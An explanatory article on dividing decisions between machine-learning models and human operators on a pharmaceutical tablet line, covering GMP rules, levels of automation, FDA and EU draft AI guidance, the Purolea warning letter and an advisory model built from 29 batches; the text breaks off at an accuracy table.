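# Combining machine learning with human operators in pharmaceutical process control

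## How a tablet line is run and who decides what

Pharmaceutical process control means keeping a drug-making process at settings that yield acceptable medicine. In a tablet factory, the operator who runs a production line or machine does much of this work. Machine learning adds a computer model trained on past production records to relate materials and settings to product quality. Some of these models only predict or recommend, and the operator decides what to do. Others are part of a control system that adjusts the equipment automatically while the operator supervises.

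Good manufacturing practice (GMP), the legally backed rules under which companies make, record and release medicines, requires written procedures. It also makes a separate department, the quality unit, responsible for approving or rejecting procedures, records and batches. Operators can therefore change settings only within instructions that the quality unit has approved. A machine-learning model added to the line must fit into the same arrangement, and its role depends on how much discretion each production step allows.

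### One batch, from powder to press

For *Integrating Artificial and Human Intelligence into Tablet Production Process*, Gams, Horvat and colleagues worked with a drug company on an immediate-release tablet, which releases its drug soon after the patient swallows it. The company makes the tablet in six steps. The measurements and settings in the table come mostly from their records of 29 batches, and the last column shows who usually makes each decision under GMP.

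| Step | What the line or laboratory measures | What people can set | Who normally decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispensing | Particle size, moisture and bulk volume of the ingredients | Which accepted deliveries go into the batch | The quality unit accepts deliveries; the formula fixes the quantities |
| Wet granulation | Impeller torque, product temperature, mixing time | Amount of liquid, spray pattern | The operator, within the approved instructions |
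| Vacuum drying and cooling | Product temperature, remaining moisture | Vacuum pressure, drying time, an extra drying cycle | The operator, after the moisture result |
| Sieving | Yield | Mesh size | Process developers, in advance |
| Final blending | Uniformity of the drug in samples of the blend | Blending time | Process developers, in advance |
| Compression | Tablet weight, thickness, hardness, disintegration time | Fill depth, compression force, punch gap, press and feeder speeds | The operator, often with automatic weight control |

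Dispensing means weighing out the drug substance and the inactive ingredients, which here include lactose and microcrystalline cellulose. The quantities leave no room for judgement, but the powders vary from one delivery to the next, and that variation carries into the later steps.

In high-shear wet granulation, a rotating blade called the impeller stirs the powder while a nozzle sprays liquid onto it. The fine particles stick together into granules, which flow better than loose powder. The mixture resists the blade more as it thickens, so the torque on the impeller indirectly shows how far granulation has gone. The batch records that Gams and colleagues used include torque readings after the first and second additions of liquid.

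Drying under vacuum removes the liquid. The loss-on-drying test measures how much weight a sample loses when heated, which shows how much moisture remains. A high result can lead to another drying cycle. Sieving then makes the granules more even in size. The last step before the press is mixing in a lubricant, which stops powder from sticking to the metal. Too little mixing leaves the drug unevenly spread, while too much coats the granules so thoroughly with lubricant that they bond poorly.

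Problems from any of these steps tend to appear at the press. In the product that Gams and colleagues studied, the measured drug content varied considerably between sampling points during compression. In the company's data, this variation was possibly linked to uneven blending and to segregation, the separation of particles by size, at the beginning and end of the run. By compression, nobody can change how the batch was granulated. The laboratory tests samples of the finished tablets, and the quality unit accepts or rejects the batch.

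### How fill depth, force and powder interact

A tablet press measures powder by volume, although the patient needs a dose by weight. On a rotary press each tablet forms in a die, a small cylindrical hole whose floor is the tip of the lower punch. The punch drops to a set distance, the fill depth, powder flows into the cavity, and a scraper levels it off. The weight of the tablet is then the area of the die multiplied by the fill depth and by the density of the powder as it lies there:

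weight = die area × fill depth × powder density

A round die 8 millimetres across, filled to a depth of 10 millimetres with granules at 0.50 grams per cubic centimetre, holds about 251 milligrams. If the next container of granules packs slightly more densely, at 0.52 grams per cubic centimetre, the same fill depth gives 261 milligrams, and every tablet is 4% overweight. Reducing the fill depth to about 9.6 millimetres restores the original weight.

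Next, the upper and lower punches squeeze the powder between them, which determines the tablet's hardness. More force pushes the particles closer together and deforms or breaks them, which creates more contact between them and makes the tablet harder. However, too much force can make tablets split into layers, and a very hard tablet may take too long to break up in the body. When the punches are set to close to a fixed gap, a die that holds more powder produces a higher force and a harder tablet, so correcting the weight also changes the hardness. Because of this link, many presses use compression force as a quick substitute for weighing.

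Moisture and particle size disturb both properties. Small particles, known as fines, fill the spaces between larger ones and raise the density, but they flow badly, so some dies fill less completely than others. Moisture changes how the granules flow and how they bond under pressure. According to Pharma Manufacturing's *A Better Batch* (2018), dry granules with many fines may need more force and make the press run harder and louder, and a skilled operator can often hear the difference. The operator may respond by changing how deep the punches enter the die, the light squeeze before the main one, the main force, or the speed of the feeder or the press.

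The same article quotes the chief executive of a contract manufacturer, who wants operators to fix problems on the spot but also to know when to call in quality staff, technical specialists or formulators. The article relies on people who train or employ operators, and it does not measure how much operators' adjustments improve the tablets. It makes clear that someone still has to work out why the powder changed, even though most modern presses adjust tablet weight automatically.

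### The limits on an adjustment

Three terms describe how much an operator can adjust the process. A critical quality attribute is a property of the product, such as tablet weight or hardness, that must stay within limits. A process parameter is a setting or condition of the process, such as fill depth or compression force. A parameter's proven acceptable range is the range that development work has shown to give acceptable product when the other parameters stay constant.

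An operator or a model that moves several settings at once can keep each one within its range and still reach a combination that nobody has tried. For example, a developer may show that a product tolerates somewhat drier granules than usual and, separately, a somewhat lower compression force. Neither experiment shows that dry granules will hold together at low force.

Regulators also use a broader concept, the design space, which covers combinations of material properties and process parameters. Under the internationally agreed *ICH guideline Q8 (R2) on pharmaceutical development* (European Medicines Agency, 2017), the manufacturer proposes a design space and the regulator assesses it. Once the space is approved, only movement outside it counts as a change to the process, and such a change would normally start a regulatory procedure. The system that Gams and colleagues built uses the narrower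 concept of proven acceptable ranges. Before a batch is made, the operator tries out settings within these ranges and looks at the predicted quality.

### Batch production, continuous production and the move away from end testing

The line described so far works in batches. Each step finishes before the next begins, and the factory can confirm the quality of the lot only at the end. In continuous production, powder enters at one end while tablets leave at the other, and instruments can monitor the material as it passes. The two overlap in practice, because a tablet press in a batch factory also runs continuously for the hours a batch lasts.

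In 2016, Lawrence Yu, then a senior drug-quality official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), announced the agency's first approval of a manufacturer's switch from batch to continuous production. He argued that continuous production is more reliable because it removes the stops and starts at which people make mistakes, Pharma Manufacturing reported. The article also gives practical reasons why most tablet makers had not switched. Some ingredients need long kneading before they form granules. Many tablets keep changing for 24 to 48 hours after compression, and a coating applied too early can crack or peel.

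The choice between continuous and batch production determines how much data is available to train a model. A continuous line produces a stream of measurements and can be corrected during a run. A batch line produces one result per batch, and batches are expensive. Gams and colleagues had 29 batches, described by 71 material properties and process parameters, from a site that did not log process data automatically.

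Regulators have pressed for more measurement during production for over two decades. In its 2004 guidance, *PAT*, FDA described the conventional approach as batch processing followed by laboratory tests on collected samples. The agency observed that most processes ran for a fixed time, with instructions such as "blend for 10 minutes", regardless of the powder's physical state that day. Raw-material standards generally covered chemical identity and purity but not properties like particle shape, so a delivery could meet its specification and still cause a product to fail.

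FDA's proposed remedy was process analytical technology (PAT), which means designing and controlling manufacturing through timely measurements of materials and processes during production. PAT is part of a wider approach called quality by design, in which the manufacturer learns during development how materials and settings affect the product and bases its controls on that knowledge. The FDA guidance and the ICH guideline both use the slogan "quality cannot be tested into products". FDA considers a process well understood when the manufacturer can explain the critical sources of variation, the process manages them, and product quality can be predicted reliably. A good predictive model is directly relevant to the last condition.

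Practice has lagged. Canzoneri, Heesakkers and colleagues (2025), writing in *Pharma 4.0* for the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE), a professional body, say that PAT "more or less failed" because companies treated it as a technical project and management never took it up as strategy. This is the judgement of insiders, not a measured result, but they favour the technology.

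### Rules, controllers and trained models

Tablet weight is a convenient case for separating four things that people often group together as automation.

A fixed rule triggers an action that someone chose in advance whenever a condition is met, for instance "reject any tablet whose compression force falls outside these limits". The action is the same whatever caused the force to change.

A simple feedback controller compares a measurement with a target and corrects in proportion to the error. If tablets come out too heavy, it reduces the fill depth, measures again and repeats. It works without information about granulation or moisture, but it can act only after an error has appeared.

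A predictive controller contains a model of how the process responds. In model predictive control (MPC), the computer compares possible sequences of settings, picks the one with the best predicted outcome within stated limits, applies the first setting in that sequence, and repeats the calculation with new measurements. It can therefore account for the effect of fill depth on hardness as well as weight.

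A trained model is a relation that a computer has extracted from examples, such as the link between granule moisture, torque and the quality of past batches. It may supply the predictions inside an MPC system or put a number on a screen, but it controls nothing on its own.

Whether a computer advises or controls does not depend on how it calculates its output. An advisory model predicts or recommends, while a person decides and acts. Under closed-loop control, a computer measures the process and changes settings without waiting for a person. The system of Gams and colleagues is advisory: the operator clicks on diagrams to try a setting and sees a predicted quality score between 1 (high quality) and 3 (rejected). Automatic weight adjustment on an ordinary press is closed-loop control and usually involves no machine learning. Drug factories have therefore long accepted computers that act on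 their own within narrow bounds. They are less used to trained models, which rely on relations that no engineer wrote down and that may not hold for material unlike the training examples.

### How far AI has reached regulated production

AI use in pharmaceutical manufacturing is limited, according to the available surveys. CRB's *Horizons* (2026) surveyed more than 400 professionals in research and manufacturing. The trade outlet BioSpace reported that 1% of respondents used AI in most or all clinical or commercial manufacturing applications, 8% were scaling it for many and 17% used it for a few. Another 31% planned to use it within three years, 31% were considering it without a formal plan, and 12% had no plans. By contrast, 56% of respondents applied AI to administrative work and 45% to drug discovery. Almost half named accuracy or quality as a major concern with AI in manufacturing, followed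 by missing validation standards.

CRB designs and builds drug factories, so it has a commercial interest in how ready the industry thinks it is. The percentages are of people, not production lines, and they cover any use of AI in manufacturing, so the share who use it to recommend or adjust process settings cannot be larger.

The best independent check is an ISPE survey that ran from late 2024 to early 2025. Its editions typically draw around 400 responses. Canzoneri and colleagues report that, among 19 technologies, AI and machine learning had the most pilot projects but relatively few implementations, small or large. They give no percentage for AI, so the survey supports CRB's general picture but doesn't confirm its numbers. Two other figures also support that picture but deserve less weight. MasterControl's *Why 69% of Pharma Companies Are Stuck Piloting AI* bases its headline number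 on more than 130 manufacturing professionals, and the company sells software to them. BioPharm International's *Digital Transformation in Biopharma* (2025) put the share still piloting or exploring at 68%, but it gave no sample size, and its percentages could come from as few as 19 respondents.

Higher figures usually come from broader survey questions. GlobalData, an analytics firm, found that 34% of 157 professionals had AI for specific functions somewhere in their organisation, according to Indian Pharma Post's *AI moves from experimentation to enterprise tool across pharma value chain* (2026). It highlighted uses in drug discovery, clinical trials and medical writing.

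Part of the delay has more to do with record-keeping than with AI. A model needs machine-readable records, but many factories still keep theirs in several places at once. *Digitalisation in European pharmaceutical manufacturing* (Fahom, Wynn and Allison, 2026) reports a survey of 51 practitioners from 35 organisations and describes digital systems running alongside paper records, spreadsheets and screenshots. Of the 48 who answered the question on barriers, 27 named old systems that do not work with newer ones. The sample was not representative, but a survey of 300 life-science leaders that MasterControl (2026) commissioned similarly found that only 43% of pharmaceutical organisations had a platform for analysing data from industrial sensors.

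Regulators have correspondingly little experience. Redmond's *Pharma 4.0™ and Artificial Intelligence (AI)* summarises a December 2025 panel that included medicines inspectors from Denmark, Austria and Spain. The regulators on the panel said they had not yet inspected any high-risk AI used in batch-release decisions.

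## Dividing decisions between the model and the operator

Running a tablet line involves many separate decisions, so a company can assign some to a model and others to an operator. Automatic weight control may change the fill depth hundreds of times in a shift, while the operator of the same press decides what to do about soft tablets. Before assigning a decision, the company has to define it narrowly enough to make someone responsible for it. "Manage compression" is too broad, but "change the fill depth by up to 0.2 millimetres to keep tablet weight on target" specifies an action, a limit and a purpose.

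The company can then ask how fast the decision must happen, how serious and reversible an error would be, whether a person could detect the error, and what the operator knows that the sensors do not measure. Few studies have measured an operator and a model working together on a drug line, so the procedure is based on general automation research and ordinary risk management. The company still has to check the result on its own equipment.

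### Time, harm, detection and knowledge

The first consideration is time, because some corrections are needed faster than a person can make them. If an operator needs two minutes to notice a change in tablet weight, decide what to do and enter a correction, a press that makes 100,000 tablets an hour will make about 3,300 in the meantime. A controller that responds in five seconds reduces that to about 140. If the operator is too slow but the model is wrong too often, the company can use a simpler automatic rule, run the press more slowly or reject the doubtful tablets.

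An error's severity and its reversibility are separate. A wrong fill depth can produce tablets with too much drug, which is serious, but the press can divert those tablets and the next correction can restore the weight. Adding too much liquid to the granulator is harder to undo, since drying removes the water but does not restore the original powder. An error in batch release is the hardest to reverse because patients may take the tablets before a recall reaches them.

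Detection is the property that companies can most easily overestimate. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a drug company that used an AI tool to classify deviations, which are departures from approved procedures, by their risk. Quality staff approved each classification, and each one looked reasonable. The company didn't notice that the tool had rated every deviation from one site as medium or low until it compared several months of results. The tool had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products, but the site it misjudged did packaging. This is one consultant's account of an office task, but a process control model could fail in the same way, for example by recommending slightly too much force for every batch from a new powder supplier.

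A short calculation shows how much depends on detection. Let *p* be the share of a model's recommendations that are wrong, *d* the share of those errors that the operator catches, and *f* the share of good recommendations that the operator mistakenly rejects. Let *L* be the loss from acting on a wrong recommendation, *R* the loss from rejecting a good one, and *T* the cost of the delay for each review. Review reduces the average loss when:

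p × d × L > (1 − p) × f × R + T

Requiring an operator to approve each recommendation does not automatically make a process safer. In an invented example, 2% of recommendations are wrong and each costs €10,000 if the operator follows it, while the operator rejects 5% of the good ones at a cost of €500 each. An operator who catches half the errors saves an average of €100 per recommendation, against €24.50 in needless rejections plus the cost of delay. An operator who catches only a tenth saves €20, which is less than the needless rejections cost, so the review does more harm than good even if it takes no time. The example puts a price on every error, which no company should do with harm to patients.

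Operators detect errors best when they have information that is independent of the model. An operator can look at wet granules and doubt a recommendation to add more liquid, but has little basis for doubting a prediction that tomorrow's tablets will be 5% too soft. Taking another measurement helps more in that case than requiring another approval.

The last property is the operator's own knowledge. Operators may know that a feeder has just come back from cleaning, that a container stood open overnight or that the press sounds different. A company can ask operators which signs they use and check whether its records include those signs. If a humidity sensor could detect the effect of the open container, the operator's advantage may be temporary. Operators need the authority to act on signs that nobody can record as data.

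These answers suggest giving fast decisions whose errors are reversible to a controller within tight limits, and slower decisions whose errors are serious or irreversible to a person who can detect those errors. If neither the operator nor a later test would reveal a serious error, human approval offers little protection, and the company needs an independent check before it uses the model.

### Grades of sharing, from a prediction to acting alone

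*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides the standard scheme for describing such divisions. It uses a ten-level scale for how much of a decision a computer takes over. The table applies this scale to fill depth.

| Level | What the computer does | Example on a tablet press |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help with the choice | The operator reads the tablet weights and chooses a depth |
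| 2 to 4 | Lists the options (2), narrows them to a few (3) or recommends one (4) | The screen recommends 9.6 millimetres, and the operator enters that or another value |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the operator approves | The operator presses "accept" and the punch moves |
| 6 | Carries out its recommendation unless the operator objects in time | The new depth takes effect after 30 seconds |
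| 7 | Acts, then always informs the operator | The punch moves and the screen shows the change |
| 8 and 9 | Acts, and informs the operator only on request (8) or when its program calls for it (9) | The operator opens a history page, or sees a message only after a large change |
| 10 | Acts without informing the operator or allowing intervention | Unsuitable for a GMP line, where staff must be able to supervise and intervene |

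Levels 2 to 5 are forms of human-in-the-loop operation, in which a person reviews or decides on a model's output before it takes effect. Level 6 is a borderline case because silence counts as approval, so an output can take effect without review if the operator is clearing a blocked chute for those 30 seconds.

Parasuraman and colleagues also separated four kinds of work that a computer can do: collecting information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each can have its own level of automation. In the advisory system of Gams and colleagues, the computer does much of the analysis and the operator chooses the settings. A press with automatic weight control automates all four kinds of work, but only for one narrow task.

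The scheme does not determine which level is best. The paper proposes judging a level first by its effects on the person, such as workload, awareness and loss of skill, and then by the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. It recommends caution about automating the choice of action when those consequences are serious, except in an emergency that leaves no time for a person to respond. An automatic nuclear reactor shutdown, for example, lets operators work out what happened without having to act in the first moments. The paper is a framework for designers and includes no trial on a drug line, but the exception applies well to a tablet press that is about to damage itself.

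### How FDA grades a model's role

FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (January 2025) proposes a risk-based method for judging AI models. The method starts with the context of use, meaning the specific job a model does and how people will use its output. "Predict tablet hardness" is an incomplete description of that context, because the prediction could appear on a screen for information or replace a laboratory test.

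FDA then combines two components into model risk. Model influence is the weight of the model's output relative to the other evidence behind a decision. Decision consequence is how serious the harm from a wrong decision could be. In one of FDA's examples, a camera system checks the fill level of every vial of an injectable drug. A wrong volume could harm a patient, so the consequence is high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample of vials by another method, so the decision to release the batch does not depend on the camera alone.

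FDA expects more evidence when the risk is higher. The law firm Faegre Drinker describes FDA's procedure as seven steps for establishing that a model's output is credible in its context of use. A company defines the question, describes the context, assesses the risk, plans its tests, carries them out, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate.

The framework covers AI output that supports regulatory decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Its concept of model influence is also useful for dividing work on a shift, though FDA did not design it for that purpose. Moving a model from level 7 to level 5 means the operator has to approve each action, but this reduces the model's influence only if the operator has other evidence and sometimes disagrees. If the operator approves every recommendation within a second, the model has almost as much influence as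 before.

According to FDA, the draft took account of more than 500 drug submissions with AI components since 2016 and more than 800 comments on two discussion papers, one of them about manufacturing. Much of this experience came from outside manufacturing.

### What the EU's draft Annex 22 would allow

The European Union's proposed rules classify models by how they work as well as by what they do. The draft, PIC/S's *Annex 22*, would add a chapter on AI to the EU's GMP guidelines. PIC/S is an international cooperation scheme for medicines inspectorates. Drapeau (2026) recounts in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that PIC/S worked on the text with the inspectors' group at the European Medicines Agency (EMA), while FDA and the UK regulator observed.

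The draft concerns critical applications, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or the integrity of data. For these it accepts only trained models that meet two conditions. The model must be static, meaning that its parameters stay frozen during use. It must also be deterministic, so that identical inputs always give identical outputs. The draft states that companies should not use the following in critical applications:

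- dynamic models, which keep learning from new data during use;
- models with probabilistic output, which may give different answers to the same input;
- generative AI, including large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

"Probabilistic" here refers only to models that can give different outputs for the same data. A model that reports an 8% chance of a soft tablet is still deterministic if it always reports 8% for that data. The draft rules out a model that retrains itself during the batch, but a static model can still improve over the years. The company can retrain it offline and put the new version through change control, the formal review of any change to an approved system.

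Some controllers are harder to classify. The draft applies to trained models, so it does not directly cover a model predictive controller built entirely from physical equations. A controller that contains a trained model with frozen parameters can meet both conditions. However, many predictive controllers also use each new measurement to correct their estimate of the current state of the process, and the draft does not clearly state whether this counts as learning when a trained model is involved.

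The EU draft's exclusion still applies when an operator makes the final decision. The draft's human-in-the-loop clauses allow less testing of the model in some cases if the company documents and monitors the operator's part, but these clauses apply to static, deterministic models. A self-updating model that recommends compression forces would therefore remain excluded even if an operator approved every change. Under FDA's approach, the company could argue that the operator's independent judgement lowers the model's influence. For non-critical uses, the EU draft allows generative AI if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that its output is suitable.

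### Consultation, the 2026 workshop and the current status

The European Commission and PIC/S consulted on the draft from 7 July to 7 October 2025. EMA (2026) reported about 1,300 public comments in its notes of a February meeting with industry associations. At that meeting, the associations asked for more flexibility, including the possible use of generative AI in critical applications if a strong risk assessment supported it. The regulators replied that they had no position yet on the points raised.

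ISPE had made a similar request in its written comments. It wanted companies to be free to use dynamic, probabilistic and generative models for critical work after rigorous evaluation, and it argued that restricting them to static models would hold back innovation. The best argument for this position is that models of different types can pose the same risk on the line. A self-updating model that can change fill depth only slightly may do less damage than a static model that controls the whole press. The argument against it is that a model that changes during use may no longer behave as it did in testing, whereas tests on a static model still describe the model in use a month later.

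EMA reopened the question in response to the request. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs EMA's group of inspectors, said in *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (O'Connell, 2026) that the drafters would consider changing the basis of the rule. The rule could be based on how a model affects quality and patients and how the company can reduce the risk, rather than on whether the model is deterministic or probabilistic.

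EMA then held an expert workshop, with an open day on 30 June 2026 and a closed session for the drafters on 1 July. Its announcement, *Good manufacturing practice*, lists the questions put to the experts. Several concern guardrails, which are automatic checks that block or contain bad output. EMA asked how much human oversight is still necessary with guardrails in place, and how to manage uses where a defect is hard to detect but could seriously affect patients. It also asked whether, for some critical decisions, "no combination of guardrails and oversight would be sufficient".

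The experts who led the discussion were not a neutral sample, as EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists a speaker from an industry or professional association for each of the six topics. EMA had also invited academics and other regulators, and its own drafters reviewed the contributions in private. Drapeau, writing in August, took the workshop as a sign that EMA might relax the exclusion, but noted that EMA had not announced any intention to do so.

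The exclusion remained in the published draft of Annex 22 in early November 2026. Bhandari's article of 4 November describes the annex as still a consultation draft. In February EMA had expected a final document by the end of the year, but the target in EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) is only to give the European Commission a final text in the last quarter of 2026, so publication could come later. The Inspectors Working Group scheduled its last meeting of the year for 25 and 26 November.

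FDA's guidance has progressed even less. FDA still labelled it "Not for implementation" in March 2026, and Drapeau described it as a draft in August. More specific advice may follow. In February, RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reported that the 2026 agenda of FDA's drug centre included new guidance on AI in manufacturing, although the centre does not have to publish everything on it.

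### The Purolea warning letter

FDA's most direct statement about human review of AI in drug manufacturing comes from an enforcement case against a small company. In October 2025, FDA inspected Purolea Cosmetics Lab in Livonia, Michigan, which made homeopathic products, including some labelled for shingles and genital herpes. FDA issued a warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), on 2 April 2026. Much of the letter covers problems unrelated to AI, including insects and filth in the building and the release of products that had not been tested for microbes.

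The company told the inspectors that it had used AI agents to help it comply with FDA's rules. The agents had produced its product specifications, procedures and master production records, the templates staff follow to make each batch. FDA found that the company had not properly reviewed these documents. The company had also distributed products without process validation, the work that shows a process can consistently make an acceptable product. It replied that it did not know about this requirement because the AI agent had never mentioned it.

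FDA cited Purolea for failing to review the AI-generated documents, under the rule that makes the quality unit responsible for approving procedures and specifications. By then the company had stopped making drugs. FDA added that if Purolea started again and used AI for GMP activities, "any output or recommendations from an AI agent must be reviewed and cleared" by an authorised member of the quality unit.

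Michael Davis, the acting head of FDA's drug centre, later made the same point more generally. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) quotes his remarks from Inside Health Policy. Davis called AI a legitimate aid, but said that an expert from the quality unit must clear any output or recommendation "before it can be acted upon". He said FDA would treat over-reliance on AI as a GMP violation.

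The letter is less novel than it may appear. BioSpace described it as apparently the first to explicitly address AI in drug manufacturing, but NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) counted it as the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI. James Boiani, a regulatory lawyer, told BioSpace that FDA had often acted against companies whose quality units failed to supervise production. He thought this case differed because software had replaced the people who should have been thinking.

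### Can the same rule cover a controller?

FDA's Purolea letter was about documents. A company produces a specification once and may use it for years, so the quality unit has time to read it. But a controller on a tablet press produces a new output every few seconds. At one every five seconds, it would produce 5,760 in an eight-hour shift.

On a broad reading, the rule covers them all. The letter refers to "any output", Davis spoke of clearance before anyone acts, and a new fill depth is an output that affects the product. Closed-loop control with a trained model would then be impossible in practice. Advisory models would also be hard to use, because FDA named the quality unit as the reviewer, but an operator usually accepts the recommendations at the press. Someone from the quality unit would have to be at the granulator to approve each suggestion about drying time.

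On a narrower reading, the quality unit approves the controller and the procedure for using it, including the model version, the settings the controller may change, the limits on each change and when the operator must take over. The controller then follows an approved procedure when it makes an adjustment, as an operator does today. Any change to the model or its limits goes back to the quality unit for approval.

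The narrower reading fits the legal background better. FDA's sentence gives developing procedures and specifications as examples, and the rules it cites concern the quality unit's oversight and the approval of written production procedures. A separate US rule, 21 CFR 211.68, expressly permits automatic and computer-controlled equipment in drug production if the manufacturer checks it routinely. Factories have used automatic weight control under these rules for years without approving each movement of a punch. A warning letter also addresses one company's violations and does not create a new rule for everyone. Arnold & Porter's *Advancing AI Adoption In Manufacturing Under The Existing FDA & EMA Frameworks* (2026) similarly argues that companies can justify and govern AI under existing GMP rules like any other control.

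But the broad wording still matters to a cautious quality department. The National Law Review article asks how much review "any output" requires and whether a well-tested tool needs less. It predicts that while FDA leaves this open, quality staff will err on the side of more review because they could be held responsible for a violation. The requirement is least clear when software does more than draft a document but does not control the process itself, such as when an AI agent recommends an unusual extra drying cycle halfway through a batch. The operator can reasonably choose that cycle if the approved instructions already allow it. Otherwise, the quality unit has to be involved, whether the idea came from software or a colleague.

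### Five decisions on one line

The table applies the procedure to a tablet line like the one Gams and colleagues studied. The levels, which refer to the scale of Parasuraman and colleagues, are a reasonable starting point for a company with a modest amount of data, but better measurements could justify a different division.

| Decision | Time available | Who decides | Level | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
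| Fill-depth correction | Seconds | The controller, within approved limits | 7 | A person is too slow, and later corrections can reverse small errors |
| Granulation end point | Minutes | The operator, with a recommendation from the model | 4 | Over-wetting is hard to undo, and the operator can examine the granules |
| Response to a hardness trend | Minutes to hours | The operator, who calls technical or quality staff if the cause is unclear | 3 | Different causes need different remedies |
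| Line stop | Seconds in an emergency | Either the machine or the operator stops the line; a person restarts it | 7 to stop, 1 to restart | A needless stop usually costs less than a missed one |
| Batch release | Hours to days | The quality unit | 1 | The law assigns the decision to people, and an error can reach patients |

Fill-depth correction is the clearest case for automation, but it needs an independent check. On a press that estimates tablet weight from compression force, drier granules that are harder to compress can raise the force without any change in weight. A controller that relies on force alone would then reduce the fill depth and make the tablets too light. Regular weighing reveals the mistake, and a limit on the total correction means the controller must call the operator before it has moved the fill depth far from its starting point.

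For the granulation end point, the model can compare the impeller torque with past batches and recommend when to stop adding liquid. With as few batches as Gams and colleagues had, many combinations of powder and moisture do not closely match any past batch, but the operator can stop the machine and look at the granules. A fixed upper limit on the amount of liquid protects against a mistake by either.

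Tablets may become softer because the dies contain less powder, the granules' moisture has changed or the blend contains too much lubricant. If the dies are underfilled, more compression force may make the tablets harder, but their weight would still be too low. If there is too much lubricant, more force may split the tablets without making them bond properly. A single recommended force would hide these differences, so it is better for the model to list a few possible causes with the measurements that support each one. Under the current EU draft, a large language model could not give this advice, because the choice directly affects product quality.

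Stopping and restarting the tablet press need different rules. Either the model or the operator should be able to stop the press without first confirming a fault. A restart requires someone to establish that the cause is gone and decide what to do with the tablets in the chute, and a sensor reading that has returned to normal is not enough to settle either question. Some stops reduce quality, for instance when granules sit in a feeder and absorb moisture, so the company should also set a time limit after which a restart needs approval from the quality unit.

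Batch release leaves enough time for people to examine the evidence. In the EU, a legally designated expert called a Qualified Person must certify each batch. A model can still help by collecting the records and highlighting unusual readings, but if reviewers look only at the highlighted readings, they will miss any problems that appear only in the others.

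## Building an advisory model from few batches and expert knowledge

To recommend settings, an advisory model needs examples that link the conditions of past batches to the quality of their tablets. A factory may have only a few dozen such batches, many of them similar. In 2014, Gams and colleagues worked with Lek, a Slovenian drug maker, to build a model from such limited data, and human experts took part in almost every step.

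The main danger with so few batches is coincidence. Suppose two of the 29 batches failed. They could have the two highest or two lowest values of a feature unrelated to quality, so that a single threshold separates them from the other 27. For any one feature, the chance of this is 2 in 406. But the researchers started with 71 features, and if these varied independently, the chance that at least one would separate the failures by luck is about 30%.

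### Grading the batches and choosing the features

A batch either passes or fails for regulatory purposes, which gives a model little to learn from when most batches pass. Three experts therefore independently graded each batch as high quality, medium quality or rejected. They relied mainly on four results: how evenly the drug was spread through the final blend, how much the drug content of tablets varied within one sampling point and between sampling points, and how far that content differed from the target at the start and end of compression. They also considered other records, including operators' comments.

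Grading gets more information out of each batch because it distinguishes a batch that barely passed from one that passed easily. But it also makes the model predict the experts' opinion. The paper doesn't report how often the three experts agreed or how the team settled disagreements. Without the agreement rate, nobody can tell how accurate a model could get before it was only reproducing one expert's personal judgment.

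The 71 features were 27 raw material properties and 44 process parameters. With help from machine learning and the experts, the researchers cut these to 54, but they removed a feature only when they had earlier evidence that it was irrelevant. In the invented example above, this cautious cut lowers the chance of a lucky split only from 30% to 23%, so most of the risk of coincidence remains.

### From decision trees to edited rules

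An operator at the granulator knows the properties of the powders and the torque on the impeller, but not how moist the granules will be after drying. To reflect what an operator knows at each stage, the researchers made seven training sets, one per stage, each containing the features of that stage and all earlier ones. According to the paper, this also gave 5–10% higher accuracy than training on a single undivided dataset.

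A standard algorithm called C4.5 then built a decision tree from each set. A decision tree sorts batches by a series of thresholds. At each step, the algorithm picks the feature and threshold that best separate the quality classes, splits the batches there, and repeats the process within each group. With few batches, the later splits may rest on two or three examples, so the tree overfits, meaning that it describes the training batches closely but predicts new ones badly.

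The published tree starts with the bulk volume of the lactose, which is the space that 5 grams of the loose powder takes up. It predicts rejection if this value is below 0.5. If the value is above 0.5, the next threshold applies to the tapped volume, the space the powder takes up after tapping has settled it. The tree predicts high quality if the tapped volume is also above 0.5. The remaining batches go through further thresholds, one of them on a compression setting that appears, from its place in the feature list, to be fill depth adjusted for the dose.

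The paper gives these volumes in millilitres per 5 grams, but that unit cannot be right for the thresholds. Five grams in half a millilitre is 10 grams per millilitre, which would make lactose about as dense as silver. The researchers probably rescaled the values, in which case 0.5 may be the middle of the range they observed.

A low bulk volume means that the lactose packs densely, which could plausibly contribute to the segregation that the company suspected in this product. But a factory often uses one delivery of lactose for several batches. If those batches did badly for another reason, such as a simultaneous change in the drug substance, the lactose would appear to be the cause. The first threshold also gives the operator nothing to adjust. The operator can use it to predict that a batch will probably fail, but the remedy would be a different delivery of lactose, which is a decision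 for the quality unit.

Most of the trees overfitted, so experts kept the branches they considered most reliable and discarded the rest. Software helped them find overlapping and redundant rules. The team turned the remaining branches into if-then rules, removed conflicts between them, and made sure every feature the experts thought important appeared at least once. This last requirement makes the rules cover more of the process, but it can add a feature even when there is little evidence for it in the 29 batches.

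The researchers wanted accurate predictions as well as readable ones, so they combined the edited rules with four standard methods in two ways. The first was a simple majority vote. The second was a meta-classifier, another decision tree that took the five methods' predictions and the original features as inputs. It relied most on the edited rules, AdaBoost (one of the standard methods), and parameters from the end of the process.

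The operator tries out settings on a screen that shows only the most influential features, two at a time. If a change makes another feature problematic, a separate window explains why. The quality score comes from the meta-classifier but the reasons come from the edited rules, so an operator could see a poor score next to rules that predict a good batch.

### What the accuracy figures measure

The paper reports these accuracies for the final prediction of a batch's quality class:

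| Method | How it makes a prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single decision tree | One series of thresholds | 72% |
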